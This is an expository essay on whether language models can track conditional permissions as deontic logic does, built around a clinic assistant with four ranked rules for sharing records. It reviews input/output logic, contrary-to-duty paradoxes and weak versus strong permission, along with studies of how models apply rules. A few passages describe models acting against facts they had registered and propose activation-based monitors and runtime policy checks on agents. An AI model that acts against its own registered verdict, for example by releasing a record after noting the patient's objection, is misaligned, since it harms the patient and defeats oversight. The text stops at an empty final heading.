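# Can language models track conditional permissions as formal normative systems do?

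## Conditional permissions and what it means to track them

A conditional permission holds only while some condition is met. Examples include "You may share the record if the requester is a treating clinician" and a fishing licence that is valid only in season. Such rules are common in laws, contracts and staff handbooks, and increasingly in the instructions that companies write for language models that answer customers, handle files and make bookings.

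Logicians and computer scientists use *norm* for any rule that obliges, forbids or permits something, usually under a condition. A *normative system* is a set of norms and a way to derive what they require or allow in a given situation. Such a system defines exactly when a conditional permission holds. This is much less clear for a language model, partly because people mean different things when they say that a model "tracks" a permission.

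### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what is obligatory, forbidden and permitted. Georg Henrik von Wright, a Finnish philosopher, established it as a modern discipline in 1951, taking the logic of necessity and possibility as his pattern. It has three basic operators. Let s stand for "the assistant shares the record". Then:

- O s means that sharing is obligatory.
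- F s means that sharing is forbidden.
- P s means that sharing is permitted.

One operator is enough to define the other two. Forbidding an act means obliging someone not to do it, so F s is short for O ¬s, where ¬ means "not". An act is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it, so P s is short for ¬O ¬s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this scheme back to William of Ockham and, more explicitly, to Leibniz.

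On these definitions, exactly one of P s and F s always holds. Logicians usually also assume that obligations do not conflict, so O s rules out O ¬s, and therefore whatever is obligatory is also permitted. This sounds odd at first because "you may" in ordinary speech tends to suggest that you may also choose not to. Deontic logic calls an act *optional* when neither doing it nor refraining from it is obligatory.

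Unlike in the logic of necessity, where whatever is necessary is true, something can be obligatory and still not happen. O ¬s and s can both hold, and when they do, someone has broken a rule.

The encyclopedia calls the definitions natural but open to challenge. The obvious worry about the definition of permission is that a rulebook permits any act it never mentions. Many writers also want a stronger notion, *strong permission*, which requires a norm that expressly allows the act.

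Logicians write O(q | p) for "if p, then q is obligatory", and P(q | p) for the matching permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports near-universal agreement that no combination of O with the ordinary "if … then" of logic captures every conditional obligation, so conditions need this further notation.

### Models, system prompts, agents and tool calls

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that takes in text and generates a reply piece by piece. It chooses each piece based on its probability given all the text so far. To turn a general model into, say, a clinic's assistant, the clinic or its software supplier writes a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message and applies to the whole conversation.

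Vendors use different terms for the message that holds a customer's instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how it wants its models to behave, reserves "system" for messages from OpenAI itself and uses "developer" for a customer's instructions. OpenAI's reference pages for programmers describe developer messages as instructions that the model should follow regardless of what the user sends. A clinic would put its rules in this message, whichever term the vendor uses.

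The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI *agent* as a system that can use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. An agent uses tools through *tool calls*, which are structured requests to other software. In the setup OpenAI describes, a message near the start lists the available tools and the syntax for each. The model generates a message addressed to one of them, ordinary software runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation, and the model then runs again on the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn.

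Some tool calls are hard or impossible to undo. OpenAI's examples are sending an email and deleting a file. Releasing a medical record is also impossible to undo once the recipient has read it.

In this basic arrangement, the model has only the text of the conversation. The rules come first, and the facts follow in whatever order people mention them. There is no separate field for storing "the patient has objected" and clearing it later, unless an engineer builds one.

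### A clinic assistant with four rules

Suppose a clinic deploys an agent that can release patients' records through a tool call. Its system prompt contains four rules and a ranking for cases where they conflict. In the table, v means "the requester is a verified treating clinician", n means "the patient has objected" and e means "there is an emergency".

| Rule | Wording | In symbols | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
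| r1 | The assistant may not share records. | F s | none |
| r2 | It may share them with a verified treating clinician. | P(s \| v) | r1 |
| r3 | It may not share them with a clinician if the patient has objected. | F(s \| v and n) | r2 |
| r4 | It may share them in an emergency. | P(s \| e) | r1 and r3 |

The ranking resolves conflicts between rules. Once a clinician has passed verification, r1 forbids sharing and r2 permits it, and on the textbook definition F s and P s contradict each other. The "beats" column shows which rule prevails. The unranked pairs do not conflict, since r1 and r3 both forbid and r2 and r4 both permit.

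The rules are invented but similar to real ones. Under US health-privacy regulations (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations), a patient may ask a provider to restrict the sharing of their data. In most cases the provider need not agree. A provider that does agree is bound by the restriction, except when the patient needs emergency treatment and the restricted information is necessary for it. Under the 2020 text published by the US Government Publishing Office (GPO, 2020), the provider may then disclose the information to another health care provider, and must ask that provider not to use or disclose it further. r3 is stricter than the American rule because the patient's objection alone is enough. r4 is looser because any emergency will do, whether or not the record would help. The clinic example also leaves out the duty that the American rule attaches to emergency disclosure.

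Suppose a clinician keeps asking for one patient's record as the situation changes. The *fact base* (the set of facts taken to be true at a given moment) changes as follows.

| Turn | What happens | Clinician verified? | Objection standing? | Emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clinician asks, without verification | no | no | no |
| 2 | The clinic verifies the clinician | yes | no | no |
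| 3 | The patient objects | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | An emergency begins | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | The emergency ends | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | The patient withdraws the objection | yes | no | no |

Each fact stays the same until an event changes it, so the clinician is still verified at turn 6. The four rules never change. The fact bases at turns 2 and 6 are identical, as are those at turns 3 and 5, although the model has to read a longer and more complicated conversation at the later turn in each pair. A model that works from the whole transcript can treat the two turns in a pair differently, which a system that works only from the present facts cannot do.

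### Four tasks

To handle this conversation properly, an assistant has to do four things:

- derive a verdict from a rule and the facts;
- settle conflicts when several rules apply;
- update when the facts or the rules change;
- act on the verdict that is now current.

It can fail at any of these while managing the rest, and most experiments test only one or two.

Deriving has had the most attention. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) defines deontic reasoning as answering questions by applying explicit rules and policies to the facts of a case, such as working out a tax bill under a statute. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems of this kind, drawn from US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. One sample problem supplies the tax statute and the facts about a taxpayer called Alice, and the model must decide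 whether it follows that her exemption for 2015 is $4,000. The statute in the tax problems runs to about 6,100 tokens (the word-sized pieces in which models process text), while the facts of a typical case take fewer than a hundred. The clinic example, by contrast, has four short rules and facts scattered through a dialogue. The facts of a tax case also don't change while the model works on it. A high score on such problems would be evidence of skill at deriving, and at settling conflicts where the statute contains exceptions, but it would leave updating untested.

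Updating covers two kinds of change that are easy to confuse. A clinic that deletes r3 from its system prompt changes the rules, whereas a patient who objects changes a fact, which affects which of the existing rules apply. The OpenAI document includes the principle that a later instruction supersedes an earlier one of equal authority. This is of little direct help with the patient's objection, which matters because of r3, not because it came later. The same document mentions a more mundane hazard. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, the software shortens it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, possibly without the user knowing.

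There is some evidence that a model can reach the right verdict and still fail to act on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, move through a nine-by-nine grid in which it had to fetch a key before it could pass a locked door. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read facts off the model's internal activations. Just before the model began to reason, the probes recovered whether it held the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy, on grid states that were not in their training data. The model still made bad moves. In three cases the researchers describe, it correctly reported, when asked separately, that a wall blocked a given direction, and then chose that direction anyway.

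Okcu and colleagues also measured the mismatch. They estimated how much the model valued each square from its own choices, then calculated how much value its actual move gave up compared with the best move available under the facts decoded by the probes. Letting the model reason before moving cut the average loss from 0.467 to 0.268. The size of this gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted the model's moves on unseen squares only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, with four moves to choose from. The wall cases are easier to interpret, but there are only three, and a wall is not a norm. The experiment does show that a fact can be readable inside a model, or even stated by it, while the model acts against that fact.

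Something similar can happen with a rule. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a study of poker decisions, compared ways of prompting three models and reports that putting the decision rule in the prompt did not reliably improve adherence to it in any of them. The reasons differed. Claude Haiku had difficulty applying the rule, while DeepSeek-Reasoner seldom misapplied it but worked from noisy estimates of how strong its hand was. Similarly, in the clinic, one assistant might misapply r3 even with the rule in its prompt, while another might apply r3 correctly but be mistaken about whether the patient has objected. Both might release the same record, but they would need quite different remedies.

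### Three readings of the question

"Can language models track conditional permissions as formal normative systems do?" can mean at least three things.

On the most modest reading, a language model tracks conditional permissions as a formal system does if the two reach the same verdict at each turn when given the same rules and events. Ordinary tests can measure this if they count the model's actions as well as its answers. The tests must also include enough permitted and prohibited cases, because an assistant that always refuses will agree with the formal system whenever the correct verdict is a prohibition.

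A more demanding reading requires *the same internal structure*, meaning that the model contains something that works as a fact base, a list of norms and a procedure for deriving conclusions from them. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, argue that it does not. A classic rule-based program has a "Tell" operation, which adds a fact to an explicit store and may revise what is already there, and an "Ask" operation, which reasons over the store to answer a question. A language model has a counterpart to "Ask" but no real "Tell", they say, because its knowledge sits in numerical weights that a conversation does not alter. Their argument is based on how the two kinds of system are built, not on an experiment. It also matters less within a single conversation, where a newly stated fact stays in the input and can affect every later reply. Even there, however,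 the earlier text is not revised, so when the patient withdraws the objection at turn 6, the sentence in which they objected remains.

Matching verdicts do not settle this question about structure, since a model could reach them by a shortcut that happens to work on the cases tested. Finding the structure would not settle the question about verdicts either, because information that a researcher can decode from a model may not drive its behaviour. Okcu and colleagues could read the relevant facts out of their model, but when they edited its internal activations over a stretch of its reasoning text, they gained only limited control over its moves. Transplanting a stretch of written reasoning from another decision redirected the moves far more strongly.

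On the strictest reading, a model must offer *the same guarantees* as a formal system. Given the same rules and facts, a deterministic program returns the same verdict every time, and anyone can trace the steps. The clinic example has three yes-or-no facts, so there are eight possible fact bases, and a person could check the formal system on all of them by hand. Nobody can do this for a model that reads free text, because a patient might phrase an objection in endless ways. A thousand correct dialogues support an estimate of how often the model goes wrong, but they do not rule out a failure in the next one.

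A formal system guarantees consistency between related inferences. If "obligatory, therefore permitted" is valid, so is its contrapositive, "not permitted, therefore not obligatory". In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested models on 640 short inferences about obligation and permission, and found that even the best performers were often inconsistent on basic steps like this one. The wording of the problems may explain part of this. One sample problem goes from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". Many people would hear "can choose to" as "optional", which would make it reasonable to reject the step. A formal system avoids this ambiguity because someone has to define "can choose to" before the system can run.

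A guarantee can also apply to the system that contains the model. Suppose the clinic places a *verifier* between the assistant and the records, a separate component that blocks any tool call the four rules forbid. If the verifier is correct and receives correct facts, no forbidden release will get through, however badly the model reasons. That would be a reason to trust the clinic's system as a whole, but not evidence that the model had derived any verdict correctly. The verifier also would not protect a patient whose objection never reached its fact base.

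## Deriving a permission from a rule and the facts

Rule r2 permits the clinic's assistant to share a record with a verified treating clinician, and at turn 2 the clinic verifies one. If no other rule interferes, the assistant may now share the record with that clinician. Logicians call this step *detachment*. It derives an unconditional verdict from a conditional norm and the facts that satisfy its condition. Detachment is hard to formalize correctly, and logicians still disagree about how it should work once somebody has broken a rule.

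### Why ordinary implication fails

In ordinary logic, "if p then q", written p → q, is false only when p is true and q is false. There are two obvious ways to build a conditional obligation from this arrow and the obligation operator O. O(a → x) puts the whole conditional inside the obligation, while a → O x puts only x inside it.

Rule r3 forbids sharing with a clinician when the patient has objected. With the arrow inside the obligation operator, it becomes O((v and n) → ¬s). On the usual reading, O p means that p is true in every acceptable course of events, so the formula requires that in each of these either r3's condition fails or the record stays private. At turn 3 the patient has objected, but we can't derive O ¬s from this, because the formula is only about acceptable courses of events and there may be none in which the patient objects. The derivation would need the extra premise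 that the patient *ought* to object, which the clinic's rules don't contain.

The permission P(v → s) is even weaker. It is short for ¬O(v and ¬s), so it rules out only an obligation to both verify the clinician and keep the record private. A clinic that banned all sharing would satisfy it, provided the clinic had no duty to verify anyone.

With the arrow outside, r3 becomes (v and n) → O ¬s, which gives the right result at turn 3. But at turn 2, before the patient objects, the condition is false, so the formula is automatically true. So is (v and n) → O s, which would *require* sharing over the patient's objection. Both would be true at turn 2 even if the clinic had never adopted r3. Likewise, at turn 1 the requester is unverified, so v → P s is true whatever the clinic's rules are. Whether a clinic has a rule shouldn't depend on whether the rule's condition currently holds.

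### Norms as pairs

Input/output logic avoids the problem by not representing norms as formulas. Makinson and van der Torre (2007), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, start from the philosophical view that norms are neither true nor false, though people can obey them, break them or criticise them by the standard of other norms. They therefore treat a norm as an ordered pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is a result. A normative system G is a set of such pairs that takes facts as input and gives verdicts as output.

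The simplest operation is

out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))).

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- A is the fact base.
- Cn(A) is everything that follows from A in ordinary logic.
- G(Cn(A)) collects the result x of every pair in G whose condition a is in Cn(A).
- The outer Cn adds everything that follows from those results.

Suppose the clinic has r3 and a second rule that the assistant must log any request from a verified clinician. Then G = {(v and n, ¬s), (v, l)}, where l means "the assistant logs the request". At turn 3 the fact base is A = {v, n, ¬e}. It lists v and n separately, so the inner Cn must combine them into r3's condition, "v and n". Both rules' conditions are in Cn(A), so G(Cn(A)) = {¬s, l}. The outer Cn adds consequences such as "¬s and l". The assistant must log the request and must not share the record.

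At turn 2 the fact base is {v, ¬n, ¬e}. "v and n" doesn't follow from it, so the output contains only l and its consequences. r3 is still in G but produces nothing. The fact v is not output as an obligation either. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, contrasts this with ordinary implication, where a and a → x yield both a and x.

Makinson and van der Torre keep explicit permissions in a second set and apply them one at a time, treating each as if it were an obligation. The permission r2 becomes the pair (v, s), which yields nothing at turn 1 and s at turn 2, where s now means "sharing is permitted". This works only because the example leaves out r1. If r1 were in G, the output at turn 2 would contain both s and ¬s, and everything follows from a contradiction. The simple operation cannot represent the clinic's ranking, so it must be extended to handle exceptions.

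One stronger version of the operation adds reasoning by cases. If the clinic must log requests from verified clinicians and must also log requests in emergencies, and the assistant has established that one of these conditions holds but not which, the simple operation yields no duty to log, but the stronger one does. Another version feeds results back in as new facts. Steen's program *rio* computes a compact description of the entire output for these and other versions. An agent in a new situation could use it to list all its current obligations instead of guessing at them and checking each guess.

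### After a wrongful release

The derivations so far use *factual detachment*, in which O q follows from the fact p and the norm O(q | p). In *deontic detachment*, O q follows from the obligation O p and the same norm. For example, if the assistant must log a request, and must date the entry if it logs one, then it must date the entry. Both patterns look sensible, but they can conflict when someone has broken a rule.

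A *contrary-to-duty* norm states what should happen if someone breaks another norm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives examples such as apologising to a friend you have hurt and paying a fine on overdue library books. Suppose the clinic's assistant wrongly shares a record, and let b stand for "the clinic sends the patient a breach notice".

1. The assistant must not share the record: O ¬s.
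2. If it does not share the record, the clinic must not send a breach notice: O(¬b | ¬s).
3. If it does share the record, the clinic must send one: O(b | s).
4. The assistant has shared the record: s.

Deontic detachment from lines 1 and 2 gives O ¬b, so the clinic must not send the notice. Factual detachment from lines 3 and 4 gives O b, so the clinic must send it. These conclusions conflict, even though any sensible clinic would want these rules. Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963, about a man who ought to go to help his neighbours and, if he goes, ought to tell them he is coming.

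The arrow formulas fail here too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows for Chisholm's version. If the arrow goes inside the obligation, line 3 becomes O(s → b), which follows from line 1 alone. No acceptable course of events contains a release, so any sentence beginning "if there is a release" is true in all of them. Line 1 would therefore also imply "If there is a release, the clinic must delete its logs." If the arrow goes outside the obligation, line 2 becomes ¬s → O ¬b, which follows from the fact that the assistant shared the record. Either way, a rule that the clinic deliberately adopted becomes redundant. Putting the arrow inside in line 2 and outside in line 3 brings back the contradiction.

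The patient needs to know that the record is out, which is a reason to give up deontic detachment. But unrestricted factual detachment also has odd results. The encyclopedia discusses a case in which someone ought not to kill, but ought to kill gently if they kill at all. If they are going to kill, factual detachment makes a gentle killing obligatory, even though they could still refrain. Similarly, if a clinic rule said that any wrongful release must at least use encryption, an assistant about to leak a record would acquire a duty to send it encrypted, when it ought to send nothing. Those who prefer deontic detachment have to explain what use a conditional norm is if the facts never trigger it. Many of them therefore allow factual detachment when the condition is *settled*, meaning that nobody can now change it. I find this persuasive for the clinic, because once the recipient has read the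 record, the release is settled and the duty to send a notice follows.

Another response is that the duties apply at different times. This works when the second duty begins after the breach, as it does with a notice. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives a case in which timing plays no part. A neighbourhood should have no dogs. If it has no dogs, it should have no warning signs, and if it has dogs, it should have warning signs. The neighbourhood does have dogs.

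The simple input/output operation uses only factual detachment, so in the clinic's case it gives ¬s and b. The version that feeds results back in does worse, because ¬s then contradicts the fact s, and every statement follows from a contradiction. Makinson and van der Torre respond by setting aside just enough norms to make the output consistent with the facts. In the clinic's case, this removes line 1 and leaves b as the output. Steen works through Chisholm's example the same way and gets the corresponding answer.

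One drawback is that the duty not to share drops out of the output, even though the assistant has only broken it. Parent and van der Torre (2017) argue in *Detachment in Normative Systems* that violations should not cancel obligations, since a speeding driver must still obey the limit. The output also depends on how the norms are worded. If one norm forbids the assistant to share or copy the record, a wrongful release removes the whole norm, including the ban on copying. If the clinic writes two separate norms, the ban on copying survives. Makinson and van der Torre recognise the problem and consider splitting such norms automatically, but remark that this "looks suspiciously like hacking". Someone writing a system prompt would hardly expect the choice between one sentence and two to change which duties remain.

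Logicians have not settled on one account. Some systems rank possible situations from better to worse, which suits contrary-to-duty cases. Others, like input/output logic, work from explicit norms and handle exceptions better. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) describes combining their strengths as a central challenge and links one system of each kind. None of r1 to r4 is a contrary-to-duty norm, so this dispute does not affect the verdicts in the six-turn example. Anyone testing what a model does after it breaks a rule itself would first have to decide which formal answer to count as correct.

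### Checking the condition and choosing the answer inside a model

The out operation checks whether the facts satisfy a norm's condition, and then looks up the result. In *Test, then Route* (August 2026), Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for a similar division inside Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. These language models are small, with roughly 4 to 12 billion parameters. Researchers can inspect and alter their internal activations, which outsiders cannot do with the leading commercial systems.

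The main rule was "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt gave the rule, eight worked examples and a new number, and the model answered with one word. The worked examples make the test weaker evidence that a model can apply a written rule, because the model might have picked up the pattern from the examples alone.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 34 in the smallest model here and 48 in the largest. At each layer it has a list of numbers, or *activation*, for every token. Thavarasa and Sukumar used *activation patching*. They ran a model on one prompt, copied the last token's activation at a single layer, pasted it into the model's run on another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed.

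The prompt that received the copy had the usual rule and a high number, so its normal answer was "dog". The copies came from three other prompts, some with a swapped rule that assigned "cat" to high numbers. The last two columns give the expected answer after the copy, depending on what the layer carries.

| Source of the copy | Source's own answer | If the layer carries the condition | If the layer carries the answer |
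|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, low number | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, high number | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, low number | dog | cat | dog |

The swapped prompts can show whether a copy carries the condition or the answer, because the two would have opposite effects on the model's output. In Gemma-3-4B, with English prompts, copies at layers 20 to 22 carried the condition. Copying from the swapped rule with a high number never changed the answer, while copying from the swapped rule with a low number changed it at least 97% of the time. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, with rates of 99% for the high number and 0% for the low number. Qwen3-8B had a longer transition, with the condition clearest at layer 23 and the answer replacing it at layer 30.

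Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the test in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. Seventeen of the 18 combinations of model and language met a standard fixed in advance. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, narrowly missed it at the layer given by their selection rule but met it at the layer where the condition was clearest. Gemma-3-4B showed the same division when the answers were "block" and "allow" or "flag" and "approve", which are closer to the decisions a deployed assistant makes.

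These middle layers probably carry whether the number is above 5, rather than just the number itself. Copying the activation at the number's own position had its largest effect at layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20, which suggests that the model had already used the number by then. A more direct test, which the study did not include, would copy activations between rules with different thresholds, since 6 is above 5 but not above 7.

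They found no general mechanism for the step from condition to answer. They trained a small set of directions in each model's activations to switch the answer between "dog" and "cat", and this worked on every held-out item. The same directions switched the answer between "fox" and "owl" at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma-3-4B, the directions still switched "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, so they seem tied to particular answer words. Training on "dog/cat" and "block/allow" together did not help with "fox/owl". A general mechanism might still exist in a form these methods would miss.

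This is partial evidence for the more demanding reading of "tracking", which requires a model to have an internal structure like a formal system's. Something in these models acts like the check on a norm's condition, but nobody has shown that they also contain a counterpart to G, which looks up the result in the same way for any pair. Each prompt had only one rule, with no exceptions or later changes. That rule dictated an answer in both cases, whereas a permission leaves the assistant free not to act.

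Success on this task does not carry over to every question about a conditional rule. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models which cases to check for violations of a rule. One sample rule was that a guard must unlock the door if it is sunny, and the right choices were the sunny day and the guard who leaves. Both Gemma models got this wrong, though they answered correctly for a similar rule about a lawyer filing a document. Two sample items are too few to estimate error rates, but finding possible violations is a different task from applying a rule to a number.

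Thavarasa and Sukumar suggest that a monitor could read a model's judgement of the condition before the model acts, and so catch cases where the action would contradict that judgement. In the clinic, it might detect that the assistant had registered the patient's objection and was about to release the record anyway. They have not tried this on a rule like the clinic's. Their conditions concerned a number or letter in the last line of the prompt, whereas a patient's objection might be a vague remark many messages earlier.

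## Permission by silence and permission by explicit rule

At turn 2 the clinic's assistant may share the record because r2 allows it. The assistant may also tell the clinician when the clinic opens, because none of the four rules concerns opening hours. Logicians treat these as different kinds of permission. An act is *weakly permitted* when no norm in force forbids it. It is *strongly permitted* when a norm explicitly allows it, or when its permission follows from such a norm.

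Sharing at turn 2 is permitted in both senses, since r2 also outranks r1. Sharing at turn 1 is permitted in neither sense. Giving out the opening hours is weakly permitted at every turn but never strongly permitted.

Makinson and van der Torre define weak permission with the same operation that yields obligations. An act x is weakly permitted under condition a if ¬x is not in out(G, a), the set of obligations that the norms G yield under a. Adding facts can remove a weak permission, because the new facts can trigger new prohibitions. If sharing is weakly permitted given v, it might still be prohibited given both v and n.

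Weak permission is also harder to establish than strong permission. Someone can show that an act is strongly permitted by pointing to a norm, but to show that it is weakly permitted, they have to rule out every derivation of a prohibition. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre note in *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic* that such underivability is difficult to handle in a system built from rules. An assistant that relies on silence likewise has to consider its whole system prompt, not just the sentence that seems relevant.

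### Static and dynamic permission

A code rarely lists everything it permits, so strong permission needs an account of what follows from the explicit permissions. Makinson and van der Torre found two such accounts, which they call forward and backward permission and later writers mostly call static and dynamic.

Let G be the set of obligations and prohibitions, as before, and let P be the set of explicit permissions. Then x is *statically permitted* under condition a if

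x ∈ out(G ∪ Q, a), where Q is empty or contains exactly one member of P.

For example, suppose G contains (v, l), the duty to log requests from verified clinicians, and P contains r2, (v, s), which permits sharing the record. Given v, the output of G together with r2 includes l, s and "l and s", so the assistant may share the record, and may both share it and log the request. When Q is empty, the output is only what G requires, so anything obligatory is also permitted.

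Limiting the calculation to one permission at a time prevents bad combinations. Olszewski, van der Torre and Parent point out that Alice may be allowed to drink and allowed to drive without being allowed to drink and drive. A person may also be free either to open a window or to close it, but using both permissions in the same calculation would produce a contradiction.

*Dynamic permission* protects explicit permissions against prohibitions added to the code later. An act x is dynamically permitted under condition a if forbidding x under a would, given the existing obligations, also forbid something that the code explicitly permits.

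Suppose a clinic has adopted only r2, so that G is empty. The three notions then give different verdicts on sharing.

| Condition | Weakly permitted? | Statically permitted? | Dynamically permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | no | yes |
| v (verified clinician) | yes | yes | yes |
| v and n (verified clinician, patient objects) | yes | yes | no |

With no condition, r2 can't support a static permission, because it applies only when v holds. But r2 does rule out a ban on all sharing, since that would also ban sharing with verified clinicians. In the last row, the static permission still holds after the patient objects, because no other rule makes the objection relevant. The clinic is nevertheless free to forbid sharing after an objection, as r3 does, because r2 would still apply whenever the patient had not objected.

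Static permission is therefore the concept a clinician needs to check whether a release is allowed today, or an auditor needs to judge it afterwards, while a manager drafting the next version of the rules needs dynamic permission. By the dynamic standard, the clinic's own r1 conflicts with r2 because r1 forbids all sharing, and the clinic can keep both only because the rules are ranked.

### Doubts about the distinction

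Not everyone accepts that there are two kinds of permission. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) reviews the dispute. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that permission has only one prescriptive sense, and that "weak" and "strong" merely describe how someone arrived at a permission within a system of norms. Other theorists doubted that it helps to see strong permissions as exceptions, because they thought these permissions add nothing but indifference towards the act. Alchourrón and Bulygin rejected this criticism.

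Governatori and colleagues reply that some permissions make sense only because they lift an existing prohibition, while others exist because there is no prohibition. It is hard to account for both with a single notion. An explicit permission can also block a prohibition that someone adds later, even when there is no existing one to lift. This is the dynamic permission in the previous table.

*Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning* (Governatori and Mullins) uses a tax law to show a practical consequence of this distinction. Section 1 of the law taxes the worldwide income of anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a year. Section 2 exempts citizens of treaty countries who keep their fiscal residence at home. Section 3 requires anyone who is exempt for another reason, and who chooses not to pay in Italy, to declare where they do pay. A visitor who stays for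 100 days has only a weak permission not to pay and must make the declaration, while a treaty citizen who stays for 200 days has a strong permission and need not.

This doesn't refute Alchourrón and Bulygin, who could say that section 3 simply refers to where an exemption came from. But a system for applying rules must keep that information, because an entry of "permitted" alone would not be enough to apply section 3.

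### When the instructions are silent

Suppose the clinician asks the assistant to correct a misspelt drug name in the record, and the assistant has a tool for editing records. All four of the clinic's rules are about sharing. On a *default-allow* reading, the assistant may make the correction because no rule forbids it, so weak permission is enough. On a *default-deny* reading, the assistant needs strong permission, which no rule gives.

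Formal policy languages require users to specify whether actions that no rule covers are allowed. *Tether* (2026) presents a language for monitoring agents in which every policy includes a default decision for such actions. Its sample policy on information flow allows them. The language in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) has a setting that denies anything not explicitly permitted. One of the paper's sample policies permits reading public documents and forbids deleting user records. Under that setting, the ban on deletion is redundant, although it could matter if someone later added a permission to delete.

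A system prompt in ordinary prose has no such setting unless its author writes one. r1 applies default-deny only to sharing, so the two readings differ on almost everything except the release of records. Default-allow would permit any harmful act that the clinic's rules don't mention, while default-deny, taken literally, would stop the assistant from giving out the opening hours. A sensible author would probably want default-deny for tool calls that change or release data and default-allow for ordinary conversation, and would need to write that in the prompt.

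Weak permission can also arise from an unresolved conflict. In Governatori and colleagues' logic, a prohibition and a permission block each other when their relative strength is unknown. If the clinic had forgotten to rank r3 and r4, then at turn 4 the system could derive neither that sharing is forbidden nor that it is strongly permitted. Sharing would therefore be weakly permitted, and a default-allow system would release the record even though one rule was written to prevent that.

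"Not permitted" can mean that some norm forbids the act, or only that no norm allows it. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) uses a policy language, AOPL, in which "not permitted" and "obliged not to" are separate statements and neither implies the other. An AOPL policy can therefore entail that an action is both not permitted and obligatory, which the paper describes as undesirable.

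### From "clinicians may" to "others may not"

Consider the following argument. Clinicians may see the record. This person is not a clinician. So this person may not see the record.

The conclusion does not follow from the permission alone. r2 has no effect when its condition is false, and another rule might permit the release, as r4 does in an emergency. If r2 were the clinic's only rule, showing the record to a stranger would even be weakly permitted. The mistake is a form of *denying the antecedent*, inferring from "if p then q" and "not p" that q is false.

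The conclusion is correct at turn 1 because r1 forbids sharing in general and no exception applies. If the clinic deleted r2, the verdict on this person would be the same. Other exceptions could still change the conclusion. If an emergency began, r4 would permit sharing with this person too, whether or not they were a clinician.

In conversation, people often accept the argument anyway, and with some reason, since telling someone that clinicians may see a record is usually pointless if everyone may see it. Some formal languages build this inference into their rules. A rule in *Tether* allows a matching action if its condition holds and denies the action if the condition fails. Translating r2 into such a rule would add a prohibition that r2 does not contain. A fair test of a language model therefore has to specify whether a general prohibition is in force, because otherwise it measures the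 model's guess about the author's intentions.

### "You may do A or B"

Suppose a rule tells the assistant that it may send a record by post or by fax. Most people would conclude that it may use the post, that it may use the fax, and that the choice is its own. This is *free choice permission*:

P(p ∨ q) → (P p and P q), where ∨ means "or".

Standard deontic logic doesn't support it. There, P(p ∨ q) requires only that some acceptable course of events includes p or q, and this could be true if faxing were forbidden. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, show what happens if someone simply adds the principle:

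1. p → (p ∨ q), by ordinary logic.
2. P p → P(p ∨ q), because standard deontic logic carries permission from p to whatever p implies.
3. P p → (P p and P q), by free choice.

Here q can be anything. If the assistant may share a record, it may also delete every record in the clinic.

Line 2 has a counterpart for obligation, *Ross's paradox*, which Alf Ross published in 1941. Standard deontic logic derives "you must post the letter or burn it" from "you must post the letter". The derived duty doesn't excuse burning the letter, which would still violate the original duty. It sounds wrong because "post it or burn it" suggests that either would do.

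Governatori and Rotolo's repair applies to strong permission. They give up line 2, since a norm that explicitly permits sharing doesn't explicitly permit "sharing or deleting". They also restrict free choice to options that are not forbidden. Writing Pₛ for strong and P𝓌 for weak permission, they adopt two principles:

- (Pₛ(p ∨ q) and O ¬p) → Pₛ q
- (Pₛ(p ∨ q) and P𝓌 p and P𝓌 q) → (Pₛ p and Pₛ q)

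If the clinic bans faxing at weekends, the assistant may use only the post on Saturday. On Monday neither option is forbidden, so it may use either. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of a dinner at which guests may eat or talk but may not talk while eating. Under unrestricted free choice, talking would be both permitted and forbidden as soon as a guest began to eat.

The repair depends on distinguishing weak from strong permission. If "permitted" just meant "not forbidden", the second principle would reduce to the claim that p and q are permitted if p and q are permitted. Governatori and Rotolo do not try to solve some problems, such as how to stop permission to eat one cookie from becoming permission to eat several.

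### What the Keio tests found

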